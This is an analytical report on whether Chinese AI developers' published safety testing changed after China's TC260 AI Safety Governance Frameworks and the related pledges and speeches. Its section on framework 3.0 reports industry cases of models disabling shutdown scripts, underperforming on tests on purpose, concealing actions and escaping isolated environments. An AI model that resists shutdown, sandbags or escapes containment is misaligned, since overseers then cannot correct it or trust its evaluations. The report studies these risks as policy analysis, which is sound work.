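# Whether Chinese AI developers' safety documentation changed after Beijing signalled concern about frontier AI risk

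## The documents, the risks and what would count as a change

Chinese companies make some of the most widely used AI models in the world, and they usually publish a report on each new model's design and test results. Since September 2024, Chinese state bodies and leaders have spoken more openly about severe dangers from AI, such as its use in weapons or cyberattacks and the loss of human control over it. Some developers have since published tests for such dangers. The official warnings may have caused this change, or it may have other causes, such as the models' growing power.

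Most of the evidence comes from four model families. Alibaba Cloud, a subsidiary of the Alibaba Group, makes Qwen. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM. It grew out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from large technology firms and state entities. Moonshot AI, a startup whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi. DeepSeek, which came out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, gives its models its own name. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiled one family from each developer and found all four available as open weights, which means that anyone can download the model's parameters and run or alter the model independently. The developer can neither recall nor monitor those copies. A company can add a filter to a chatbot it runs after launch, but it cannot add one to files on other people's computers, so what it learns before releasing open weights matters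 more.

### What developers publish

The fullest account of a model is usually its technical report, a paper on its design, training and test results. It shows what the developer measured and was willing to disclose, but not what it tested privately or decided not to test. These reports usually come out a few days or weeks after the model. Meinhardt and colleagues put the gap at two days for DeepSeek-R1, a week and a half for GLM-4.5, two weeks for Qwen3 and two and a half weeks for Kimi K2. Well after R1's release, DeepSeek also published a peer-reviewed account of the model with a 12-page safety report. One model can therefore have two documents with different contents, and each needs its own date.

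A model card is the shorter description on a model's download page. People who download the model are likely to see it, but it often has room for little more than a score. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) gives a checklist of what a useful card would add: the size of the test set, whether a human or another model judged the answers, whether the developer repeated its safety tests after further training, and how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Without these details, readers can learn little from a figure like "98% safe".

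A company-wide risk policy covers all of a company's models. It sets out the dangers the company watches for and what the company will do if a model proves too dangerous. Such a policy is evidence of a commitment, but not of how any particular model performed. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme technological risks, grades AI companies separately on risk assessment and safety frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba each received a D for risk assessment and an F for their safety frameworks, while Z.ai received a D+ and a D-. Moonshot was not among the eight companies graded.

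Results also appear in release blogs and developer documentation. *EvalCards* (2025) used all of these sources, along with linked test repositories, to fill in standard summaries for three models, and marked anything still missing as unavailable. The lack of results in a technical report is therefore weak evidence that the developer published none. The results that do exist come from the developers themselves, without common standards or independent checks. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* makes the same complaint about the industry worldwide.

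### Two meanings of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a safety result in a Chinese document may concern either of two quite different problems.

Content security is the regulatory aim of keeping illegal, politically sensitive or harmful material out of a model's output. A tester might enter the prompt "Tell me about the Tiananmen Square protests." A Chinese regulator would pass the model if it declined to answer or gave an answer the regulator found acceptable.

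Frontier risk, which DeepSeek and the European Union's rules call systemic risk, is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models. It covers cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model has the skills to cause such harm. For example, a tester might give a model the source code of a file-transfer program, ask it to find an unreported flaw and write a program that exploits it, and then check whether the exploit works. A refusal does not show that the model lacks the skill, because users can often train refusals out of a model with open weights while the skill remains.

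Some test questions could fall under either content safety or frontier risk. China's list of content risks includes the promotion of terrorism, so a developer could include questions about weapons in a content test. A published refusal rate for those questions would describe how the model responds to them, but evidence about frontier risk would have to measure how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals.

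### What the rules already required

Chinese developers were testing for content security before the first official signal in September 2024 because the law required it. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and providers whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The academics Zou and Zhang describe the measures as particularly concerned with information content. The duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Research and development that never reaches that public is exempt, which suggests that a public chatbot triggers the duty but a file of model weights alone may not.

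TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, set numerical thresholds for the assessment in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, released on 29 February 2024. The document lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, breaches of copyright and unreliable answers. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history. Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that these tests use plain questions and do not require providers to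 try to trick the model into misbehaving.

The results go to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of AI services. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, reconstructs the process from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. The company submits its self-assessment and test questions, and gives officials accounts so they can try the model before launch. It may then have to retrain the model several times before the CAC is satisfied. The government publishes the names of models that pass, 190 of them by August 2024, but not the names of those that don't. The 2023 measures do not require companies to publish their scores, and officials who take part in an assessment must keep commercial secrets confidential.

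A developer may therefore have run a content-security test even if its technical report gives no result. A published result is poor evidence of a response to new concern about frontier risk, because the developer may only be publishing work that the law already required.

However, one sentence in the same TC260 document tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks from AI that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and from AI that people could use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document sets no test or pass mark for any of these risks. In May 2024 a draft national standard based on it left the sentence out, as Bit Wise noticed. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), keeps 31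 content risks and adds no frontier category. So official interest in frontier risk predates September 2024, and the content rules were not its main channel afterwards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, still regard control of politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules.

### A scale for comparing documents

The five-step disclosure scale below is used to compare documents as different as a two-page model card and a long technical report. It was made for this report and is not an established index.

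| Step | What the document contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safety result | A statement that the company takes safety seriously |
| 1 | Content-security results | The share of politically sensitive questions the model refused |
| 2 | General misuse or jailbreak tests | The share of disguised harmful requests that the model answered |
| 3 | A frontier-risk test with results | The number of hacking tasks the model completed |
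| 4 | A release decision tied to such a test | A delay to the weights because of the hacking result |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The rating of a document is the highest step it reaches.

An invented example shows how the steps work. In the introduction to its technical report on a model called Lotus-2, a company called Lotus says that safety is central to its mission. That statement comes with no result, so on its own it would leave the report at step 0. A table showing that the model refused 97% of questions about politics and discrimination raises the report to step 1. The team also describes 1,200 jailbreak prompts, 8% of which succeeded, and this raises it to step 2. An appendix covers 40 tasks in which the model had to break into a test computer. The report reaches step 3 because the team states that the model completed 11 of them and discusses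 what an attacker could do with that skill.

The last page of Lotus-2's report reads, "After evaluation, we consider Lotus-2 suitable for release." The report is at step 3 rather than step 4 because a reader cannot tell whether any hacking score would have changed the decision. It would have reached step 4 if Lotus had written that it set a limit of 20 completed tasks in advance and released the weights because the model stayed under it.

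Suppose Lotus also promises, in a company policy, to withhold any model above that limit. The report's rating stays the same because the policy contains no decision about Lotus-2. If the policy counted towards every model the company makes, a single promise would look like a series of results. Policies therefore need to be covered separately from the model documents.

The scale is crude. A report with one small hacking test reaches step 3, as does a report with a month of testing for biological weapons risks. A document can also reach that step without any content-security results. Developers may list hacking scores among their coding results as a selling point, so a score counts at step 3 only if the developer treats it as a sign of possible harm. Step 4 is demanding compared with usual practice in the field. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which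 covers open-weight developers generally, found no mention of staged deployment (widening access to a model gradually) in the technical reports it examined.

### Why the timing is weak evidence

Researchers can't choose which developers Beijing warns about AI risk, so the nearest substitute for an experiment is a natural experiment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some groups and not others, or exposes them to different degrees. One example in the paper is Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, introduced in 2018. Researchers compared alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland before and after the change with the trend in England, which had no such policy.

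The method needs a known date and a comparison group, and nothing else that affects only one side may change at the same moment. If those conditions hold, the estimate is a subtraction:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose Chinese documents rose from an average of step 1 to step 2.5 after a signal, while foreign documents rose from 2 to 3. The Chinese average rose by half a step more than the foreign one, and the signal might explain that difference. This calculation is more precise than the data justify, because the steps are ranks and the distance between 1 and 2 need not equal the distance between 3 and 4.

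In the Chinese case, all of these conditions are doubtful. The relevant events happened close together. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, covers January to March 2025. It reports a warning at Davos from one of China's seven most senior officials, the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, safety commitments by companies, and plans for technical standards on frontier risks. A model document from that summer comes after all of them, so its date can't show which of them influenced it.

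A good comparison group is also hard to find. Every Chinese developer could hear the same speeches. Western developers were not an unaffected comparison group either, because new European and American rules reached them during the same period and they were revising their policies for reasons of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for instance, urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. Developers in general were also becoming less open. Fudan University, in a commentary on the 2026 AI Index report, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

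Some of the companies also helped write the official guidance that might have influenced them. TC260 names Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu among the organisations that drafted its 2024 requirements, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek among the drafters of the 2025 national standard. Moonshot appears on neither list. Both documents are content rules, but Alibaba also contributed to the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer. A company already concerned about a risk may both help write official guidance on it and publish tests for it. The guidance would then appear to have caused tests that the company would have published anyway. *Natural Experiments* (Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2017) treats this kind of selective exposure as a key challenge for the method, and advises weighing other explanations even when a large effect follows quickly.

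Growth in capability is the hardest of those explanations to rule out. A developer has little reason to publish a hacking test of a model that can barely program, because the result is uninteresting. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by December 2025 the best Chinese open models were close behind the leading closed American ones. Developers might have started testing for frontier risk around then whatever Beijing said.

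The same paper's timeline of notable releases also includes no Moonshot model before February 2025, so it gives no earlier Moonshot release for comparison. Each company has released so few flagship models that one cautious manager or one unusually thorough paper can produce what looks like a trend.

Finally, a signal can affect a document only after some delay. A team has to choose a test, run it on a nearly finished model, write up the result and get permission to publish, and much of a report's content takes shape months before release. For all four developers, a document released less than three months after a signal is therefore not attributed to that signal. The three-month lead time is an assumption, and a conclusion that would fail at two months or at six deserves little confidence. Under this rule, Qwen2.5, released on 19 September 2024, came too early to have been influenced by the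 first framework, published that same month. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December, came just late enough for influence to be possible. By the summer of 2025, a new document would come more than three months after several signals, and its date alone could not show which of them, if any, had influenced it.

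## The AI Safety Governance Frameworks of 2024, 2025 and 2026

The content rules barely address frontier risk, but TC260 covers it in a separate series, the AI Safety Governance Frameworks. The committee has released a new version every September since 2024, during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. A developer that included a hacking test in a 2026 technical report may simply have been complying with the frameworks, if they called for developers to test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results. If the frameworks didn't call for anything to be published, the developer must have had another reason to publish the test.

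### Version 1.0: a list of dangers

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* came out on 9 September 2024. According to Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC orchestrated the release and TC260 gathered views from across the AI field. Geopolitechs calls the framework a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law.

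A TC260 document can matter without being law. Jia Kai (贾开), in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, points out that the committee's Basic Safety Requirements were not mandatory either, but gave companies and officials a reference for the security assessment required by the 2023 measures. Version 1.0's passages on frontier risk were not tied to any comparable requirement. The framework's stated purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals China put to other governments in 2023.

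The frontier risks are scattered through a long list. Cyberattack appears among the "cyberspace risks", where TC260 said AI could find and exploit vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails. Weapons appear under the misuse of dual-use technologies, meaning those with civilian and military uses. TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for "non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control comes last, as an ethical risk, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbirth. TC260 said future systems might gather resources, copy themselves and become self-aware, "attempting to seize control from humans".

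The remedies address some risks better than others. For weapons, TC260 told developers to keep sensitive data on the subject out of training, and asked for better ways to trace what people use AI systems for. The measures listed for cyberspace risks protect the model from tampering and personal data from leaks, but do not address users who want help with hacking. The two measures listed for ethical risks are checks against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government, and neither would show whether a developer's model was likely to copy itself.

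Version 1.0 is mostly favourable to open weights. TC260 wanted AI technology released "under open-source terms" to strengthen China's supply chain. The nearest thing to a warning is an entry on reuse, which notes that flaws in a foundation model (a general model that others build on) can pass to the models derived from it. Version 1.0 does not mention that someone might download a model and train away its refusals. Downloading a model would also defeat the attempt to trace what people use it for.

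Concordia AI noticed the new subject matter at the time, reporting the framework in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #17*, under a headline about "frontier risks". September 2024 is therefore a fair date for the first signal of Beijing's concern, though that signal consisted of warnings with few instructions.

### Version 2.0: a fuller account of extreme risks

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) led the work with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. The announcement classes the framework as a "technical document" of the standards committee, which gives it the same status as the Basic Safety Requirements. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also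 non-regulatory guidance, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

Sheehan and Singer also considered whether the framework was written for foreign governments or Chinese companies. Both versions came with an official English translation and call for international cooperation. However, Cybersecurity Week is a domestic event, and at the United Nations meetings a week later China promoted a different initiative. They conclude that the framework is mainly for readers in China, which makes it more plausible that developers took it as a message to them.

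Sheehan and Singer compare the 2025 framework with version 1.0, from 2024, and find the main changes in three areas: open-source models, the effects of AI on work and society, and catastrophic risks. The 2024 text stated the weapons danger in a sentence, and the 2025 text adds an explanation of how it arises. It says that developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can also look up outside documents while answering. TC260 described the result as a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities". Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training takes in dual-use knowledge. But the remedy they quote, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, was already in version 1.0 in the same words.

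Version 2.0 of the framework moved loss of control from the end of a list to the opening principles. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, cites Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who identified the principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control as new in this version. TC260 repeated the 2024 language about self-copying and self-aware systems, and added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence could not be ruled out. A new appendix calls for human control at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", but neither would work on models whose weights people had already downloaded.

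TC260 now gave what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights, warning that open foundation models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Its proposed response is a single sentence asking for stronger assessment of security flaws that spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Such an assessment could also miss dangerous capabilities, because a model that is very good at breaking into computers has no flaw in the ordinary engineering sense. A developer could search it carefully for flaws without measuring that skill. The changes Sheehan and Singer single out do not include cyberattack.

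Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists five levels, from low to "extremely serious" risk. The grade depends on where and how widely people use the AI, and on how intelligent it is.

This kind of grade suits a finished product, such as a hospital's diagnostic assistant, whose setting and number of users are known. A developer that releases open weights doesn't know how many people will use the model, or whether they will use it to write birthday cards or to run equipment at a power station. Of the three factors, only the level of intelligence is a property of the model itself. The published descriptions of the grading system don't include the kind of capability limit a developer would need to decide whether to release a model, such as the ability to complete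 20 hacking tasks.

Geopolitechs describes the change from 2024 to 2025 as a shift from a declaration to an operating manual. The new guidelines contain over 30 measures, arranged by stage of a system's life instead of by who is responsible. Its examples include being able to return to an earlier version of a model, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities, and keeping logs. These are sensible engineering practices, and a company could adopt all of them without changing its technical report.

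### Version 3.0: incidents instead of predictions

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, and other institutes and companies as authors. The CAC again guided the work.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that within a year AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and attackers had become able to automate their work on a larger scale. TC260 also wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. It called for "attention and vigilance" about whether the speed and direction of that progress might exceed human foresight and control. The emphasis had shifted towards hacking and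 control of AI, and the preface does not mention chemical or biological weapons, although the document builds on the earlier versions.

The principle on loss of control carried over from the 2025 version, but TC260 now applied it to agents, AI systems that can plan and act with tools, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the principle ends with an undertaking to keep AI under human control at all times, and Xi Jinping said much the same in Washington later that month.

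The larger change is in how TC260 treated misbehaving models. The 2024 framework described an AI that resisted people as a future possibility, in its chapter on ethics. The 2026 framework also listed such behaviour in its first group of risks, those inherent in the model, alongside false answers and unreliable safeguards. TC260 wrote that, to finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

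A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models, told to shut down, edited or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable assessment. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and into real systems. TC260 concluded that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety tests. A developer that took this seriously would have a reason to publish how it ran a test as well as the score, because a low score on a hacking test could mean that the model lacked the skill or hid it.

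Cyberattack now has its own category with three parts. The first is the spread of attack skills to people who can give instructions in ordinary language, and who might even build autonomous cyberweapons. The second is that older defences, which rely on fixed rules and known samples, may fail against attacks that adapt. The third is that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form the intention to attack a system and carry out the attack on its own. For instance, an agent asked to collect files from a server might break into a locked folder. TC260 reported that advanced models had repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks during research and testing.

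Version 3.0 is blunter than its predecessors about open weights. TC260 wrote that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticised closed models for opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit. Chinese developers have made a similar case for openness, promoting open weights partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). The framework therefore gives developers grounds for caution about releasing weights as well as an argument for releasing them.

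Finally, TC260 called for work on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, and listed risks to human survival among those that require timely action. The equivalent passage in Version 1.0 named national security, the public interest and individual rights. On norms, TC260 committed to studying the problem, but the wording contains none that a company could follow yet. The same opening section still makes AI development the first priority.

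### How guidance can put pressure on a company

Version 3.0 is no more binding than the others. In an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, published by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡) of the China University of Political Science and Law said companies might comply anyway because regulators could use the framework as a yardstick when supervising them, and consumers might trust companies that followed it. Consumer trust depends on people knowing what a company has done, so it could encourage companies to publish even without an instruction to do so. However, Wen was describing how the system ought to work and gave no example of a company that had responded this way.

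The other route is technical standards. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 published a draft plan of standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0. The standards they describe as finished by October covered labels for AI-generated content, which is closer to the old content rules than to frontier risk. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. *AI Safety in China #26* lists risk grading, agent safety and safety guardrails among the committee's priorities for 2026.

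Progress on the most severe risks looks slower. In September 2025 TC260 also issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but *AI Safety in China #23* found that they did not explicitly address frontier risks. The same issue concluded that a revision of existing legislation, which added provisions on AI, gave developers no new binding obligations. In late 2025 developers could reasonably have expected stricter rules eventually, but they had no deadline to meet.

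### Testing, reporting to the state and publishing

A developer can test a model and keep the results private, give them to officials, or publish them. The testing appears in a technical report only if the developer publishes the results.

The 2024 framework's guidelines say developers should evaluate safety and security regularly, set the aims and scope of each test beforehand, and build varied sets of test questions. They recommend manual and automated methods, and simulations in sandboxes, which are closed environments where a model cannot damage anything outside. Developers should then write "detailed test reports" that analyse any problems and propose improvements.

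The safer reading of version 1.0 of the framework is that it permits frontier-risk tests and gives reasons for them but doesn't require any. TC260 listed weapons and cyberattack as risks and asked for safety tests, so a careful developer might conclude that the tests should cover both. But the guidelines mention neither, and they let the developer choose a test's "safety and security dimensions". The specific measures against weapons cover training data and end use, so they would not show how much a finished model could help someone build a weapon. A developer could comply by testing only for bias and false answers.

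The main addition on this point in version 2.0 is a recommendation for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer think a good system of evaluations will be critical if China wants to make frontier AI safer without heavy regulation, but they consider the science of measurement immature in China and elsewhere. The recommendation is a national policy plan for building the means of testing, and does not specify which dangerous capabilities Alibaba or DeepSeek should measure before a release.

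Official explanations of version 3.0 put more weight on testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun (李阳春), of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. The tests should change as the technology does. Wang Zhiwei (王志伟), of the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrail tests would fit step 2 of the disclosure scale, but none of these three kinds of test would measure how well a model could hack or advise on a pathogen.

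In 2024 TC260 wanted AI systems registered if they passed an unspecified threshold of computing and reasoning power, or if people used them in certain sectors. It also told service providers to report security incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to the authorities. That duty applies to whoever runs the service and begins when something goes wrong, so it would not produce a report on a model's abilities before release. TC260 named no recipient for developers' test reports. The regulators' reviews and spot checks that Li described in 2026 come closer to a duty to share test results with the state. If companies test for frontier risks under that arrangement, officials may learn a good deal that is never made public.

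The strongest wording on publication is in version 1.0, which asks developers and providers "to properly disclose" the principles, capacities, uses and safety risks of their technology. The framework also asks service providers to publicise what their products can and cannot do. The word "properly" is weak grounds for reading this as a request for test results, because the framework sets no minimum for the evidence behind a disclosure. A sentence such as "this model may produce false or harmful answers" discloses a risk without giving any results.

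The later versions do not appear to have gone further by asking developers to publish their test results. Geopolitechs, SESEC and Sheehan and Singer report no such request in version 2.0. Neither Xinhua's notice nor the CCTV coverage mentions one in version 3.0, although both experts quoted on testing work for bodies that helped write the framework. The only strict rule for open models that the coverage mentions applies to their users. Version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which reprinted the CCTV interview in full.

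### What a fully compliant developer would have published

If Lotus, the invented company used to explain the disclosure scale, had followed version 1.0 to the letter, its report on Lotus-2 would have gained a section on what the model does, how people should and should not use it, and what could go wrong. In private, the team would have removed sensitive weapons data, run safety tests and written up the results. Lotus would not have had to publish those results, so the report could have stayed at step 0 of the scale.

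Under version 2.0, Lotus would have done more internal safety work. It would have checked for flaws inherited from any open model it had built on, made sure it could return to an earlier version, and added an emergency stop to its own chatbot. Its public report might have mentioned these precautions, but would not have needed a new table of results. If Lotus had published its score on 40 hacking tasks and discussed what an attacker could do with that skill, it would have gone beyond what the framework called for.

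Version 3.0 would have given the team more reason to run those hacking tasks and to check whether the model was concealing its abilities. The team would also have had to keep its self-assessment in a form that outside testers and regulators could examine. According to the official accounts, the public report could still have stayed the same. Under the three-month rule, only documents from 14 December 2026 onwards can count as responses to version 3.0, so no model report released by 6 December does. With a two-month lead time, reports from mid-November onwards would qualify.

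## The safety association, the company pledges and the leaders' speeches

If developers were not asked to publish frontier-risk tests in the frameworks, they might have been asked elsewhere. In December 2024 a group of Chinese AI companies signed safety pledges, and in February 2025 leading research institutes launched a national AI safety association. Senior officials, including Xi Jinping, were also speaking about AI safety more often and more plainly.

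### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States have AI safety institutes, government bodies whose staff test advanced models for skills such as hacking. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found that CnAISDA mainly represented China in talks with foreign institutes and advised the government, and that it showed few signs of testing models.

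Concordia AI lists eight founding members for the association. Three are academic: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Three are state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Two are think tanks with government ties: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development. None of the four developers is on the list. Z.ai has the closest connection, because it grew out of Tsinghua, where the association has its address and many of its experts.

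The association cannot require anything of developers. According to Singer and colleagues, its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear and involves no binding safety rules. Members including CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy have run their own model evaluations, which range from checking for output harmful to China's national image to testing whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these evaluations is sometimes hard to judge.

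Any influence on developers is therefore more likely to come through the association's people. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment think tank gave the example of Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and headed a new working group on technical standards for AI safety. That group's standards could eventually bind developers, which the association cannot do.

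CnAISDA may already be losing its diplomatic role. In September 2025, Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, to replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Xi promoted the proposal again in late 2025, though *AI Safety in China #23* noted that details were still sparse. The organisation was founded in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan's (青原) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, names it alongside the United Nations as a platform for global governance but does not mention CnAISDA.

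CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutes suited to technical talks with foreign institutes, while the new organisation recruits countries. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes the new organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. It has probably overtaken CnAISDA as China's most prominent public representative on AI, but there is no sign that it has any more power over what developers put in their technical reports.

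### The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

The companies' own pledges have more to do with what goes into a report. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. This voluntary code came from the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and a founder of CnAISDA. Concordia AI names eight of the signatories. Moonshot is not among those eight, so it is unclear whether it signed.

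The signatories promised rigorous safety and security tests, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, says the red-teaming is meant to identify severe threats. The companies also promised to be open with the public and governments about their frontier models' capabilities, limits and risks. They agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, allow outside oversight and take suitable precautions with open-source projects.

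A company that kept both promises could easily have produced a step 3 document on the disclosure scale, because it would have tested for severe threats and told the public what its model could do. But the published descriptions of the code, like the frameworks, include no duty to release the results of any particular test.

Much of the Chinese code's wording resembles that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The main difference is that the Chinese code puts less weight on limits for dangerous capabilities. The Seoul signatories agreed to set such limits and to plan what they would do if a model crossed them. Without a limit, a developer can hardly reach step 4. Singer suggests that such limits may have looked too restrictive at a time when the government wanted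 to reassure the technology industry after an earlier crackdown.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit itself. It signed four months before the first framework, so if it later published frontier-risk tests, it may have been acting on that promise.

CAICT made some effort to follow up the Chinese code. It asked signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. It offered as examples the policies in which OpenAI and Anthropic explain how they judge dangerous capabilities. But the signatories' details were self-reported to a body close to the government. The code has no binding enforcement, and there is no known public check on whether the 17 companies have kept their commitments.

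The Future of Life Institute gave the safety frameworks of Alibaba and DeepSeek F grades after both companies had signed the Chinese code, although it was not measuring compliance with that code. In May 2026 Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese developers' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level that it is in the US labs". He thought the companies were already doing so much compliance work for their own government that they did not add voluntary tests. If so, the content rules may have held back the frontier-risk testing that Chinese officials were beginning to talk about.

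Companies could still have read the code as a sign that regulation was coming. Singer points out that an earlier pledge, developed by the same alliance in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this had a reason to start frontier testing before it was required.

### The leaders' words, 2024 to early 2026

The Party's leadership had raised AI safety before the first framework, but in general terms. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets long-term policy, called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The plenum treated this as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. The phrase could cover anything from deepfakes to rogue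 AI, so September 2024 remains the better date for the first signal specifically about frontier risk.

Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and China's top science and technology official, spoke about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, and said China would "not engage in reckless international competition". He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI took the term "gray rhino" seriously because Chinese officials seldom use it, and when they had used it about finance, concrete government action had tended to accompany it. However, Ding was speaking about rivalry between countries, and the speech gave developers little to act on.

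China then began to include AI safety in routine security planning. A revised national emergency plan in February 2025 listed AI safety risks among those to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, Xi presented AI safety as part of national security.

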